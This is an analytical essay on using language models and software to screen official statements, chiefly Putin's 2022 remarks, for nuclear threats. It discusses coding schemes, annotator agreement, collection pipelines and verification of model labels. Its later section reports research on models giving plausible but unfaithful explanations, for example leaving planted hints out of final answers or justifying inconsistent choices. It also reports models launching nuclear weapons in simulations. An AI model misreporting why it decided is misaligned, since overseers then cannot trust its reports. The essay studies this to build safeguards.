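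Specialists read the passage differently within days. President Biden spoke of "overt nuclear threats". Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, Sept. 16-23, 2022* (2022) took Putin to mean that Russia would use nuclear weapons, if needed, to defend the parts of Ukraine it was about to annex. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 21* concluded that readers should not take the speech as an explicit threat of that kind. It found nothing in the wording that departed from formal Kremlin policy or earlier statements by Russian officials.

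The choice between R1 and R2 depends on that dispute. The code is R1 if Putin was restating doctrine and R2 if he was extending it to newly annexed land, which nobody could know from the passage without also knowing about the referendums Russia had planned for that week. The documentation makes a mistake easy, because Horovitz and Smetana list "we will use all the means available" as typical R2 wording. A model that matched the phrase would choose R2 with confidence and might never compare the speech with the doctrine.

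The third statement is a long answer that Putin gave on 27 October at the Valdai Club, a yearly meeting with foreign policy experts, when an audience member asked whether the world was on the verge of nuclear use. In the Kremlin's English transcript (2022), he first said that the danger would last as long as nuclear weapons existed. He then said that Russia had never raised the subject itself: "All we did was hint in response to statements made by Western leaders." He accused Ukraine of planning to set off a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material, and to blame Russia for a nuclear strike. He said Russia had no political or military need for such a strike. He told his critics to read the Russian doctrine, which explains when Russia would consider using nuclear weapons. In reply to another question, he offered to resume talks with the United States on strategic stability.

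This answer contains R7, R8 and R1 within a few minutes, and perhaps R6 at the start. The headline of a press report carried by the Atlanta radio station WABE, *Russia's Putin says he won't use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* (2022), would fit R8 alone. But Putin said he saw no need to use them, which is weaker than promising not to, and his reference to the doctrine kept the option open. A program limited to one label per document will lose most of this answer, so programs have to label passages or allow several labels for one text.

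The SWP codes below are readings of the published definitions, and the codes in SWP's own dataset may differ.

| | 8 February | 21 September | 27 October | What a coder needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWP category | R6, perhaps R2 | R2 or R1 | R1, R7, R8, perhaps R6 | Text, plus the doctrine to separate R1 from R2 |
| Leader with launch authority? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text, plus a list of who holds the authority |
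| Clear demand? | Implied | Implied | None | Text |
| Losses meet the criteria for use? | No | Disputed | Unclear | Doctrine and battlefield reports |
| Immediate action necessary? | No | Possibly | Unclear | Battlefield reports and intelligence |
| Perkovich's own verdict | Allusion | Serious threat | Relieving manipulation | All of these |

The only statement Perkovich counts as a threat is Putin's speech of 21 September, and its wording does little to set it apart. The speech had no deadline and no explicit demand, which Perkovich elsewhere requires of a credible threat. He relied on the state of the front and on secret intelligence that no reader of the speech had. If Putin had said the same words in a quiet month, Perkovich would presumably have called them an allusion. So a screen limited to the text of statements could not have used his criteria to pick this one out of VOA's 135.

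### What a model may fill in

A model can reasonably fill in what a careful reader could establish from the text alone, and should leave the rest blank for an analyst. The record for 21 September might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker and office | Vladimir Putin, president |
| Form | Address to the nation |
| Reference to nuclear weapons | Indirect: "all weapon systems", and a charge of nuclear blackmail by others |
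| Condition | A threat to Russia's territorial integrity |
| Consequence | Use of all available weapon systems |
| Demand | Not stated |
| Time limit | Not stated |
| Denial of intent, or offer of talks | Not stated |
| Nuclear order, test or deployment announced | Not stated |

"Not stated" serves the same purpose as Perkovich's grey. Without it, a model that has to fill in "Demand" may invent a demand. A program can add launch authority from a list of office-holders, so the model does not have to guess.

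Perkovich's third and fourth questions are for the analyst, as are judgements about whether a statement is sincere and whether an announced alert is a gesture or a preparation. The choice between R1 and R2 is partly a task for the model and partly one for the analyst. Given the text of the doctrine, a model could compare Putin's condition with it and report the differences in wording. But someone would have to supply the answer to whether "our country" was about to include Kherson, because that depends on events.

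### Measuring agreement between experts

Before researchers test a model on a category, they need to know whether people can apply that category. For example, two experts could separately mark the same 100 passages as coercive or not.

| | Expert B: coercive | Expert B: not coercive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: coercive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Expert A: not coercive | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

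They agree on 90 passages out of 100, which sounds excellent. But both experts call most passages "not coercive", so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Expert A uses "coercive" for 10 per cent of passages and so does Expert B, so by chance they would both choose it 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent of the time. They would both choose "not coercive" 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 per cent of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 82 per cent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

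kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 is a fairer summary than the 90 per cent, because the two experts agreed on only five of the 15 passages that at least one of them called coercive.

Suppose a team builds a model that labels passages exactly as Expert B does, then tests it against Expert A's labels. The model finds five of the ten passages A labelled coercive, a recall of 50 per cent, and A disagrees with half of its flags, a precision of 50 per cent. These scores look poor, even though the model's labels match a qualified expert's. If another model also scored 50 per cent, the team could not tell whether its labels were simply wrong or fitted a different but defensible definition of coercion. The experts can agree on final labels, as the two officers did for the posts about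 North Korea and Iran, but a third expert might have chosen differently.

*The Limits of De-politicizing—and Also of Annotation*, a 2026 conference paper by Gong, Hopkins and Wolken, compares human and machine labels for 1,950 posts by 20 Russian-language news outlets on the social network VK. Five undergraduates labelled the posts, two reading the Russian and three reading English translations made by a language model. Two OpenAI models each labelled the posts in both languages.

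The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle more than two coders. An alpha of 0.8 is conventionally considered high, and anything below 0.667 is considered too low even for tentative conclusions. They scored one of the models, GPT-o3-mini, against the majority of the human labels using F1, a single figure that is high only when both precision and recall are high.

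| Label | Agreement among people | Agreement among machine labels | Model's F1 against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Putin | 0.887 | 0.940 | 0.92 |
| Political | 0.519 | 0.826 | 0.84 |
| Mentions the Russian government | 0.338 | 0.718 | 0.68 |
| Good news for the government | 0.208 | 0.537 | 0.39 |
| Bad news for the government | 0.148 | 0.446 | 0.23 |

The model did worst on the labels that people could not agree on. It scored low on bad news partly because the label was rare, with people giving it to under 3 per cent of posts. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low score, though, because only 7 per cent of posts mentioned Putin and the model found nearly all of those. On bad news, the model matched the human majority for 94 per cent of posts but missed 27 of the 40 that people had marked, so the 94 per cent is misleading in the same way as the 90 per cent in the kappa example.

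The machine labels also agreed with one another more than the human labels did, for every category in the table. This doesn't mean the machine labels are accurate, because the two models come from one company and probably share many tendencies, so they can both interpret a vague category in the same doubtful way.

Gong and colleagues first called a post political if it had any relevance to politics or government. After studying the coders' disagreements, they narrowed this to explicit references to matters such as government policy, military action or diplomacy, and ruled that naming a leader was not enough. Agreement on the final version was still only 0.519. Splitting a question in two helped somewhat. When they considered only posts that a coder had marked as mentioning the government, agreement on bad news rose from 0.148 to 0.309. On the more subjective labels, coders who read Russian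 agreed with each other more than those who read translations.

The coders were students and the texts were short news items, so experts reading official statements might do better. Still, the results favour the plain fields in the record above over a single label of "threat". Even among plain fields, though, coders agreed far less on "mentions the Russian government" than on "mentions Putin", presumably because they had to decide who belongs to the government. "Mentions nuclear weapons" would also need a careful definition, because Putin's October answer dealt with power stations and a dirty bomb as well as nuclear weapons, and his September promise covered nuclear weapons without naming them.

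Gong and colleagues could work around some of the unreliable labels because they wanted monthly trends. With a statistical correction, errors on single posts can cancel out over thousands of posts. This doesn't help with screening official statements, where an analyst needs the right label on a single important statement.

### Statements that nobody can code beyond dispute

Perkovich doubts that better definitions will solve the problem. He writes that most statements cannot be coded as threat or allusion in a way that would be "indisputable in politics or statistical analysis". Governments are vague on purpose, because vagueness frightens more people and leaves room to retreat. Leaders themselves may not know what they would do. Governments also have legal reasons to be vague. A lawyer for US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, wrote that American policy had always been to avoid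 direct nuclear threats and to speak of considering all available options.

Perkovich's account of the 1969 Soviet border conflict with China shows how vague signalling can be. That September, Victor Louis, a Soviet writer with known KGB connections, wrote in the *London Evening News* that Soviet nuclear installations were aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities. He ended by reporting no noticeable preparations for war in Moscow. A coder could argue that the article was a threat, a reassurance or both, or that it wasn't an official statement at all because Louis wasn't an official.

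The objection is hard to answer if the aim is to count threats or to show that they work, and the spread between 1 and 135 supports it. But screening only needs a rule for what an analyst should read, and people who disagree about what a passage means may well agree that someone should read it. One possible rule would flag any passage in an official statement that refers to nuclear weapons or forces, directly or by a phrase such as "all available means", or that attaches a grave consequence to another state's act. It would include denials and offers of talks. All three of Putin's statements meet this rule, whether the September speech was R1 or R2. Computing kappa on a few hundred passages would show whether experts agree on it.

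A wide rule need not flag more statements than an analyst can read. VOA's loose definition produced about four a month from top Russian officials. Including lower-ranking speakers and state media would raise that number, as would a crisis, and someone would then have to decide which statements to read first. Sorting them by apparent gravity would reintroduce the disputed categories. Sorting by fields that people can agree on, such as the speaker's office or the presence of a condition, avoids much of that problem, though it would rank a vague hint from a president's trusted adviser too low. The rule would also miss Louis's article, which a collection of official sources would never have contained.

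Stock phrases are the hardest to classify. Perkovich would not call "all options are on the table" a nuclear threat, because it clarifies nothing, and a screening rule that excluded it would leave analysts somewhat less to read. But he says senior officials in the Biden administration avoided the phrase throughout the war in Ukraine, so if one of them had used it, analysts in Moscow would have wanted to know that day.

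## Building the screen, from collection to reading queue

Once a team has coding rules, it needs software to collect official statements, apply the rules and pass the results to analysts. A language model does only part of this work, and the rest is ordinary programming. The programming matters just as much, because later steps cannot recover a statement that an earlier step lost.

### Collecting sources and saving copies

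The team starts by listing the websites, newspapers and social media channels it will collect. For each one, it records who speaks there, how senior they are and which forms of statement they use. Gaps in the list are hard to notice later. *Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* takes its Foreign Ministry texts from the section of the ministry's website that holds speeches by the minister, Sergey Lavrov, which suits a study of him. But Horovitz and Smetana name Maria Zakharova, the ministry's spokeswoman, and the former president Dmitry Medvedev among the officials who warn that events may get out of control. A screen that collected only the minister's speeches and the Kremlin's transcripts would miss most of what those two say.

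The software should collect statements from speakers of every rank and use seniority only to help decide how soon an analyst reads them. North Korea's 2021 campaign against "double-dealing" began with a low-ranking commentary, so a list limited to senior speakers would have picked up the campaign days late.

For the Russian collection, the team used two programs for each site. The first recorded the address and identification number of every speech in the site's listings. The second fetched the pages on that list, so the team could check that none was missing. The Kremlin gives the Russian and English versions of a speech the same number, which makes them easy to pair.

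Two of the team's shortcuts would be mistakes in a crisis. Their program skips any speech it has already saved, so it would miss a later edit. It also skips any page that the site reports as missing, so it would not record the deletion of a statement. A screen should instead save each page with the time of collection, recheck recent pages at intervals, keep every version and alert an analyst when a page changes or disappears.

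Governments change pages after publishing them. In March 2026 the Kremlin published a greeting from Putin for International Women's Day in which he stopped to clear his throat and asked to start again. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Accidentally Publishes Outtake of Putin's Women's Day Address* (2026) reports that the Kremlin deleted the video and replaced it with a shorter one. That edit was inconsequential, but a team without a saved copy could lose an important sentence in the same way. The White House also corrected its transcript of the 2018 Helsinki news conference, which, according to PolitiFact, at first lacked a reporter's question to Putin about whether he had wanted Trump to win the election.

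Saved copies don't help if a government edits the text before publishing it. CBS News' *China ignores questions on expelled journalist* describes a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing at which 14 of 18 questions concerned the expulsion of an Al Jazeera reporter. The official transcript had only the other four. The Kremlin's transcript of President Macron's remarks beside Putin in 2019 left out every phrase that mentioned elections. The Kremlin's spokesman blamed the interpreting, according to Meduza's *Kremlin website removes the word elections from transcript of Macron speech* (2019).

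To find omissions like these, a team has to compare the transcript with a recording, a press report or the version in another language. Comparing the Russian and English versions would have revealed an omission from Putin's own remarks in Helsinki. The Kremlin's Russian transcript dropped the "we" from his statement that "we" had held the 2014 referendum in Crimea, but the English translation kept it, as Meduza's *Kremlin's transcript of Putin's remarks in Helsinki redacts admission* (2018) reports.

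Analysts need old pages as a baseline. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's website shows only about two years of press conferences at a time. Mochtak and Turcsanyi (2021), in *Studying Chinese Foreign Policy Narratives*, copied the site in 2018, 2019 and 2021, then recovered transcripts back to October 2002 from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A team that starts collecting when a crisis begins may also have to recover older statements from an archive.

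### Duplicates and long speeches

State agencies, ministries and newspapers often carry the same text, and an analyst wants to read it only once. But analysts who use Lee's method also need to know whether the text ran at home or only abroad. So the software should group the copies under one entry and record the outlet and time of each.

The program can find exact copies by computing a hash for each text, a short string of characters that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. It can find near-copies by measuring how many short word sequences two texts share. It should keep near-copies, preferably showing them with the changes marked, because dropping this year's anniversary telegram for being almost the same as last year's could discard the only new words in it. When one official repeats another's warning, the program should record a new statement,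 since the repetition may mean that the warning has become policy.

Long texts need to be split into passages. The median Russian transcript on the Kremlin's site has 763 words, but the longest has 33,352. Questions and changes of speaker are natural places to split them. Mochtak and Turcsanyi collected 21,355 question-and-answer pairs, which became 22,946 after they split questions that covered several subjects. Splitting a long address can separate a condition from its consequence, so passages should overlap. Each passage should also include the speaker's name, the date and any question it answers.

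Splitting also gives long speeches more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose a filter reads passages of 300 words, each overlapping the last by 50, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless passages. If the errors are independent, the median transcript, with three passages, has about a 3 per cent chance of at least one false flag, and the longest, with 134, has a 74 per cent chance. The screen should therefore send analysts the flagged passage with some surrounding text, not the whole speech.

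### The original language or a translation

Official English versions are convenient but incomplete. Of the 13,340 Russian transcripts on the Kremlin's site, 3,246 (almost a quarter) have no English counterpart, and some others are only partly translated. Official translators may also change the tone. Mokry (2022) cites a study of Chinese government work reports, which portrayed the government as modest and inclusive in Chinese but as competent and responsible in English. Screening only the English versions would therefore capture only what the government wants foreigners to see.

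The team working on the Russian speeches filled the gaps with machine translation, using a free program on segments of up to 4,000 characters. They had first tried to sort the Russian originals by topic with statistical software, but the topics were not coherent or stable enough to use. Large language models can process Russian directly, so a team no longer has to translate statements before sorting them. I would label the original and give the analyst a translation beside it, so that someone who knows the language can at least spot a mistranslated threat.

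The language of the instructions may also affect the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put models in simulated crises and changed only the language of the prompt. In two of the scenarios, three Claude models launched nuclear weapons five times in 180 runs in Japanese, compared with 52 times in English. Five models from other companies launched almost every time in every language. Giving the instructions in English but asking for reasoning in Japanese also made launches less likely. Deciding whether to launch is a different task from labelling a statement, so a screen may not behave this way, but a team can easily check by running the same statements with its instructions in each language.

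### Four kinds of first filter

The first filter selects passages for closer reading. A false alarm here adds only a little work to the second stage, so the team should set the filter to pass anything doubtful, much as the Los Alamos analysts sent on every Maybe.

| Method | Cost | Transparency | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Very low | Anyone can see which word matched | Threats in unexpected words |
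| Topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together | Low to run, but people must interpret the groups | The word groups are visible, though often puzzling | Rare subjects, and single sentences in long texts |
| Trained classifier, which learns from labelled examples | High at first, because experts must label examples, then low | It gives a score but no reason | Statements unlike its examples |
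| Prompted language model, which follows written instructions | Low to set up, highest to run | The instructions are readable, but not how the model applies them | Statements that it misreads |

A passage in Putin's speech of 24 February 2022, the day the invasion of Ukraine began, shows how a keyword search can miss a nuclear signal. He warned that anyone who interfered would meet an immediate response and "consequences that you have never faced in your history". Horovitz and Smetana give this as a good example of R2, their category for coercive nuclear signals. The warning does not mention nuclear weapons, so searching it for "nuclear", "missile" or "warhead" would find nothing.

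Elsewhere in the speech Putin called Russia one of the most powerful nuclear states, so a search of the full text would have flagged the speech. But a search of individual passages, or of news flashes that carried only the warning sentence, would have missed the warning. The team could add "consequences" to its list, but officials also use that word about sanctions, floods and budgets, and the next veiled threat may well be worded differently.

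A language model with the R2 definition in its instructions is more likely to catch this sentence, because it can search for a condition joined to a grave outcome, whatever the wording. Catching it would prove little, though, since the sentence is famous and probably appears many times in the model's training data, along with comments on what it meant.

### The Los Alamos test

LeMay and colleagues published one of the few full comparisons of software and analysts on documents about nuclear signalling. They did the work in 2023 and 2024 but used a type of topic model that dates from 2003, so the comparison is a historical baseline and weak evidence about current language models. The 404 documents were presidential directives, 297 from the Reagan administration, 67 from Bush's and 40 from Clinton's.

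The team set the program, a topic model, to find 40 topics. It returned a list of words for each, such as "missile", "strategic", "cruise", "minuteman" and "deploy". The analysts then matched each topic with up to three of their seven signal categories, or with "Other" if it was irrelevant. The program flagged a directive if the directive contained the word "nuclear" and "Other" topics made up less than half of it.

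The program marked 146 directives as relevant and the analysts marked 134. The totals differ by only 12, or 3 per cent of the collection, but the program and the analysts disagreed on 59 directives. The program flagged 36 that the analysts had rejected, and the analysts chose 23 that the program had not flagged.

When the team reviewed the 59, they found that the analysts had been wrong about 13. Eight of the 36 extra directives were relevant after all, and five of the 23 that only the analysts had chosen were not. The remaining 28 and 18 were the program's errors, which gives these final results:

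| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flagged | 118 | 28 | 146 |
| Program did not flag | 18 | 240 | 258 |
| Total | 136 | 268 | 404 |

The program was right about 358 of the 404 directives (118 + 240), an accuracy of 89 per cent. Its precision was 81 per cent (118 of 146) and its recall was 87 per cent (118 of 136). The published count of directives that the analysts first marked, 134, is off by one, but the difference is too small to matter. The disagreements imply a count of 133, and the totals for the three administrations also add up to 133.

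The recall figure is probably too high, because the team reviewed only the directives on which the program and the analysts disagreed, not the 235 that both had rejected. Both could have missed a directive that discussed deterrence late in the text without using the word "nuclear". The program needed that word, and the analysts were told to read the first section of each directive and search the rest for the same word.

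Scanning also caused problems because stamps and other marks covered words in 53 of the directives. Analysts could often read around these marks when the software could not. The program would reject a document if a stamp covered its only use of the word "nuclear". Most official statements now appear as digital text, but six of the Russian pages on the Kremlin's site had only images. A screen should send pages like that to a person.

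The program was much worse at classifying directives by topic. It assigned 80 to the funding category, compared with the analysts' 23, and 125 to new or existing programmes, compared with their 64. The totals for movements of forces were almost equal, at 31 and 30, but nobody compared them document by document, so the program and the analysts may have disagreed there too. These counts should be treated with caution, because LeMay and colleagues give the program's total for arms control as 65 in one place but give 101 for the Reagan years alone in another.

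About a third of the directives were relevant. Relevant items are far rarer in a stream of crisis statements, so a filter with the same error rates would have much lower precision there. LeMay and colleagues concluded that the model should lean towards giving analysts everything that might be relevant. In a 2025 epilogue, they added that newer tools might give entirely different results.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

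Trained classifiers can do well if they have enough labelled examples. Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021), in *NUKELM*, built one to identify research abstracts related to the nuclear fuel cycle, a task for which they considered simple keyword searches insufficient. It reached 83 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall. They had 198,564 labelled abstracts because a US government database had already assigned each one a subject. With only 754 examples, neither of the two versions they compared did well. Governments don't label their own threats, so a team building a screen would have to pay experts to label every example.

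A language model can reduce experts' work by labelling examples for them to check. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, used a model this way as one stage of a longer process. They first removed spam and impersonal posts, then selected the posts relevant to values or politics. This filtering removed most of the posts before the expensive step, in which the model labelled the rest.

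*Understanding LLM Performance Gaps* (Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, is the closest recent comparison of trained and prompted models. The researchers collected about 1,000 texts in each of English, Lithuanian and Russian from Lithuanian news sites and social media. Trained annotators marked whether each text was for or against Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the United States and China. The researchers then fine-tuned four small open models, adjusting them with labelled examples, and compared them with GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model given only instructions or a few similar examples.

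The small fine-tuned models did better, with best F1 scores of 0.76 in English, 0.72 in Lithuanian and 0.70 in Russian. Giving a model five similar labelled examples with each text raised its score by 0.07 to 0.20 over instructions alone. Any team that has a reference set can add such examples with little effort.

These results are weaker evidence for fine-tuning than they seem. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so a current model might do better from instructions alone. The texts were also mostly comments and news, not official statements. The gap between languages is uncertain too, because the margin of error for Russian runs from 0.56 to 0.83, which includes the English score. The report says a team reading 1,000 Russian posts a day would get more than 300 additional errors compared with English. But its own scores imply roughly 300 Russian errors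 in total, of which between 65 and 90 would be additional.

I think the best starting point for a new screen is a prompted language model combined with a short keyword list. The first filter should pass a statement if either one flags it. The list catches plain references to nuclear weapons even when the model fails, and the model catches some of the veiled ones. A team can also change the model's instructions in minutes, whereas a classifier needs new examples. Once analysts have corrected a few thousand labels, the team can use them to train a small classifier and test whether it misses as few relevant statements at a lower cost.

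### Labels with quotations

RuBase's two-stage design makes sense because detailed labelling takes more work per passage than filtering. In the second stage, the model fills in the fields from the coding rules and writes "Not stated" where the text doesn't give the information. The language model used to find where speeches in the Russian speech collection took place was likewise instructed to answer "UNKNOWN" if the text named no venue.

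The model should also copy out the exact words that support its answer in each field it fills. For the warning of 24 February, the condition field would include the quotation "Whoever tries to interfere with us", and the consequence field would include the words about history. The nuclear weapons field would read "Not stated".

Ordinary software then searches the saved page for each quotation. It should ignore differences in spacing and quotation-mark style, but not in wording. If it finds the quotation, it stores the position so that an analyst can jump to it. If not, the model gets one more try, and after that a person looks at the passage. The search should run on the text in the original language, because a match in a translation shows only that the words are in the translation.

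This check catches invented quotations, a well-known error of language models, but not real quotations with the wrong label. For example, Putin accused others of nuclear blackmail in his September 2022 mobilization speech, and a model could quote those words exactly but record them as his own threat. Kremlin transcripts also include questions from journalists and remarks by foreign leaders, so an exact quotation can still be attributed to the wrong speaker. The software can prevent some of these mistakes by storing who spoke each passage and comparing that name with the speaker field.

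A model can also cut a quotation so that its meaning changes. If an official says "we will use nuclear weapons only if the state itself is in danger", a model that quotes only the first five words matches the page but leaves out the condition. Requiring the model to quote whole sentences helps, though the sentence before the quotation may still contain a denial.

The check doesn't help with omissions either, because a discarded statement or a field marked "Not stated" has no quotation to verify. It also can't detect what a government removed. A quotation from the Kremlin's Russian transcript from Helsinki would pass, even though Putin had said something else.

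### Sending statements to reading queues

The last step puts the labelled statements in order. Simple written rules are better than asking the model how urgent a statement seems, because analysts can read the rules and dispute them. For example, one rule could put a statement at the top if its speaker has authority over nuclear weapons and attaches a grave consequence to another state's act. The warning of 24 February would qualify even though it doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A second queue could hold routine restatements of doctrine, and a third could hold pages that a government has edited or deleted.

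The screen also needs an "unsure" queue for statements it could not settle, such as passages whose quotations failed the check, pages with no readable text, and statements that the model labelled differently on two runs. If the model has to choose between "flag" and "discard" for all of these, it will discard some with no record of the doubt. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues suggest reviewing Russian material at a rate 50 per cent higher than the rest and adjusting its alert threshold. A team can do both by sending more borderline cases in its weaker languages to the unsure queue.

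If that queue grows faster than analysts can clear it, some items will in effect be discarded unread, so the team should set a deadline for a person to open each one. When the queue overflows, the team can shrink it by fixing the most common cause, which may be as simple as a badly scanned newspaper. The team should also keep discarded items searchable, along with their saved copies, so that it can rerun the screen on them whenever the coding rules change.

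## How a model's judgement can look right and be wrong

Suppose a screening model labels a foreign ministry's statement as a routine restatement of doctrine and gives two reasons: the ministry has used the same wording before, and the statement sets no new condition. A colleague might give the same reasons, so an analyst with a long queue will probably accept the label. But the model may have based the label on something else, such as the statement's dull heading, and still have written those reasons.

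### Why a convincing reason is weak evidence

A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. If it gives the label first, it writes reasons that suit the label, without using any record of what produced the label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what led to the decision. Asking for the reasons first doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, and can change the label. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Technical language may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. A generalist reading about North Korea is in the layperson's position.

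*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation in a way that a team can test. The team inserts a detail into the text and checks whether the decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if, and only if, it changed the decision. For example, if adding "deputy" to a minister's title moves a statement from urgent to routine, the explanation should mention rank. An explanation that cites only the statement's wording is unfaithful, even if everything it says about the wording is true.

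A model's final explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) planted hints in questions given to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5 per cent of the working but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Keyword matching is a crude measure, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. When the supplier provides the working, a team should therefore store it along with the final explanation.

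The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. The observer, another model, saw a short profile of, say, a patient, along with the first model's answer. It then guessed what the first model would answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

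gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 84 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent on this measure. A model's own explanations also helped the observer more than explanations written for it by other models, even stronger ones, so a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides.

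But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and said its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, so it chose to hit the men both times. An analyst who read only the first explanation would have found it reasonable. A model could similarly excuse one government's threat as "no new condition" and flag the same words from another. The rate for official statements may differ, because these tests used short profiles and yes-or-no decisions.

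### Checking a reason by editing the text

Analysts can check an explanation of a model's answer by changing the supposed cause and running the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method. In one example, the model Gemma 3 described a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, although the error looked like poor arithmetic. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

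The researchers don't treat even these tested explanations as the truth. They write that many are compelling but probably wrong in part or missing an important cause, so they count only the measured effect of each edit as evidence. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped predict the effect of an edit. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost one or two dollars.

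That is too much work for every statement but practical for a disputed one. An analyst could replace the speaker's name with that of a more junior official, or "unprecedented consequences" with "consequences", and run each version several times. The edited text should be something that someone might really have published. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that unnatural edits can themselves trigger a reaction from the model, such as a refusal, from which the analyst would learn nothing about the original label.

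### What explanations do to readers

Explanations can make people trust a wrong label more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US Army's research laboratory, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. A further analysis suggested that much of the extra trust was in wrong predictions. Telling the model to write plainly therefore can't solve the problem.

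Another experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), had a better result. People answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, and those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5 per cent. Even so, they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

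The difference may arise because readers could check the explanations in one task but not the other. A reader can test each step of an explanation of a logic question against the argument on the page, whereas nothing in a student's profile shows whether he will pass. If that is the reason, a screen should point to the words in the statement and the coding rule they meet. An explanation of what the speaker was trying to achieve gives the analyst little to check and may only encourage automation bias.

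A search in October 2026 found no published test of how current models label official statements, though some may exist. The evidence on specific errors therefore comes from older models and related tasks.

### Meaning that isn't in the text

The closest study is *Automated Claim–Evidence Extraction for Political Discourse Analysis* (Choi and Kim, 2025). It tested GPT-o3 Mini, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and EXAONE 7.8B, a smaller model specialised in Korean, on all 87 editorials that *Rodong Sinmun*, North Korea's ruling party newspaper, published in 2021. The models read the editorials in the original Korean. Much stronger models have since replaced the first three, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

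Each model had to identify an editorial's main argument, quote a passage in support, interpret the political objective and write a summary. It did this twice, once with instructions alone and once with a single expert-written example. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 to 5, and one expert checked about 30 per cent of them. For comparison, the researchers had reports that specialists at a South Korean security institute had written on the editorials. The table shows the score with instructions alone first and the score with an example second.

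| Model | Fit between claim and quotation | Accuracy | Hallucination (1 = none, 5 = severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 Mini | 4.99 / 5.00 | 4.94 / 4.85 | 4.52 / 4.21 |
| Claude 3.7 | 4.99 / 4.95 | 4.90 / 4.75 | 4.75 / 4.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 4.95 / 4.99 | 4.80 / 4.72 | 4.92 / 4.92 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 4.95 / 4.80 | 4.31 / 3.86 | 4.47 / 4.57 |

These scores contradict one another. Under the published grading rules, an accuracy score of 5 means that an answer fully matches the facts of the editorial, while a hallucination score of 5 means that embellishment or speculation has severely distorted it, so an average answer can hardly deserve both. GPT-4o gave one answer a hallucination score of 5, and the only fault it cited was that the answer called a speech by Kim Jong Un "historic" when the editorial had not. GPT-4o may have applied the hallucination scale far too harshly or the accuracy scale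 too generously. Choi and Kim found it lenient, and it gave high marks for coherence to some answers with clear logical faults.

The grader's scores rose and fell with the human expert's, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.78 out of a maximum of 1. But two graders can rank answers similarly and still disagree about how bad they are. Choi and Kim also report that giving the models an example brought them closer to expert analysis, but the accuracy scores fell for all four models. The correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the expert's mostly rose, but that measures the grader, not the models.

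The individual cases are better evidence than the averages. One editorial called on readers to carry out the first year's tasks of a new five-year plan. Gemini described it as a demand for unconditional obedience to the party, which is a common description of North Korean propaganda but was not this editorial's purpose. Choi and Kim call such errors interpretive hallucinations. Another editorial marked the anniversary of Kim Jong Il's appointment as general secretary, but EXAONE interpreted it as mostly about his son.

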